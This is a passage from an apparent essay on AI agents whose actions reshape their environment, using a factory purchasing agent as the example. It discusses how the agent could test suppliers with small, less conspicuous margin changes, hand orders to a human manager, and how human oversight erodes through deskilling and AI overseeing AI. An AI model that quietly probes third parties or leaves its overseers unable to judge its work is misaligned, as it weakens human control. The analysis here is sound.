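This approach still needs errors to become visible in time and a fallback that stays safe. It also misses harm that the model predicts correctly. If suppliers have learned to charge €15 and the model has learned to predict that price, the forecast error is zero and no alarm goes off. Yet the factory now pays 50% more than it used to, and its own agent may have caused the increase.

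### Planning for what the agent will learn

An agent can also prepare for a change before any alarm goes off. The belief-space filter for pedestrians does this by accounting for what the robot could learn later. A purchasing agent could apply the same reasoning to κ.

Suppose the suppliers' response gain is either 0.5 or 0.9. If the error rises to €3, the factory will need a margin of €4 at a gain of 0.5, which it can afford, or €12 at a gain of 0.9, which it can't. The agent can find out which gain is right before an emergency by temporarily widening the margin by €1. If the suppliers respond as strongly as the bound allows, invoices will rise by 50 cents at the lower gain or 90 cents at the higher one. If invoices also vary by about €1 for other reasons, the agent will need roughly 25 orders, or half a year, to tell the two gains apart. Widening the margin by only 20 cents would be less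 conspicuous but would take about 625 orders, or 12 years.

If κ turns out to be 0.9, the factory can sign a contract or build up stock before prices jump. A filter that responds only after errors occur would not detect the need until every other customer was trying to do the same.

Of the five counterparts, this one depends most on the unknown belonging to a known class, because the agent can plan only for possibilities on its list. If the list contains only two values of κ, the agent won't plan for the supplier selling its remaining stock to a competitor. The belief-space filter also failed far more often when the person did something it had ruled out. The agent also needs a harmless test, and suppliers must respond in a crisis as they did during the test. A supplier that goes along with a gradual change in a quiet year may behave quite differently when parts are scarce.

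### Handing decisions to people

The agent could pass every order above €13 per part to the factory's purchasing manager. The manager can phone a supplier, hear that a port is on strike and agree on a temporary price, even if the agent's world model doesn't include strikes. People can also change the rules, for example by renegotiating a contract, whereas a filter can only choose among the actions available to it.

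Trivedi and colleagues give another reason to involve people. People affected by a decision should be able to contest it, add information that only they have and demand a justification, and an AI system wouldn't make that possible just by predicting everyone's reactions perfectly. For example, a small supplier that loses its biggest customer is more likely to be heard if a person is responsible for the decision.

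Human attention is limited, though. If an agent places 3,000 orders a day and refers 1% of them, a manager who spends ten minutes on each needs five hours a day. The agent also has to recognise which orders to refer. And the fallback has to keep things safe until the answer arrives, so asking doesn't help a factory with two weeks of stock if the answer takes three weeks.

The agent can also weaken people's judgement. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical future for radiology in which junior doctors learn from images that an AI system has already marked, while senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise. Both then miss the errors that the AI misses. The doctors confirm its suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. A purchasing manager who sees only the agent's difficult cases could similarly lose touch with the market. Casper and Mindermann describe a related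 problem at AI companies, which increasingly use AI to oversee AI. The people in charge may then struggle to understand the oversight system.

This arrangement misses harm that looks routine. If prices rise by 1% a month, no single order seems worth questioning until prices have risen by 30%, a little over two years later. A manager who judges each order by its price also has no reason to notice that a supplier is going bankrupt.

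The factory can reduce some of these problems by having the manager place one order in ten without seeing the agent's recommendation. This keeps the manager in practice and shows how suppliers treat a different buyer. But the agent has already changed the suppliers' habits, so the comparison can't show what they would charge if the factory had never used the agent.
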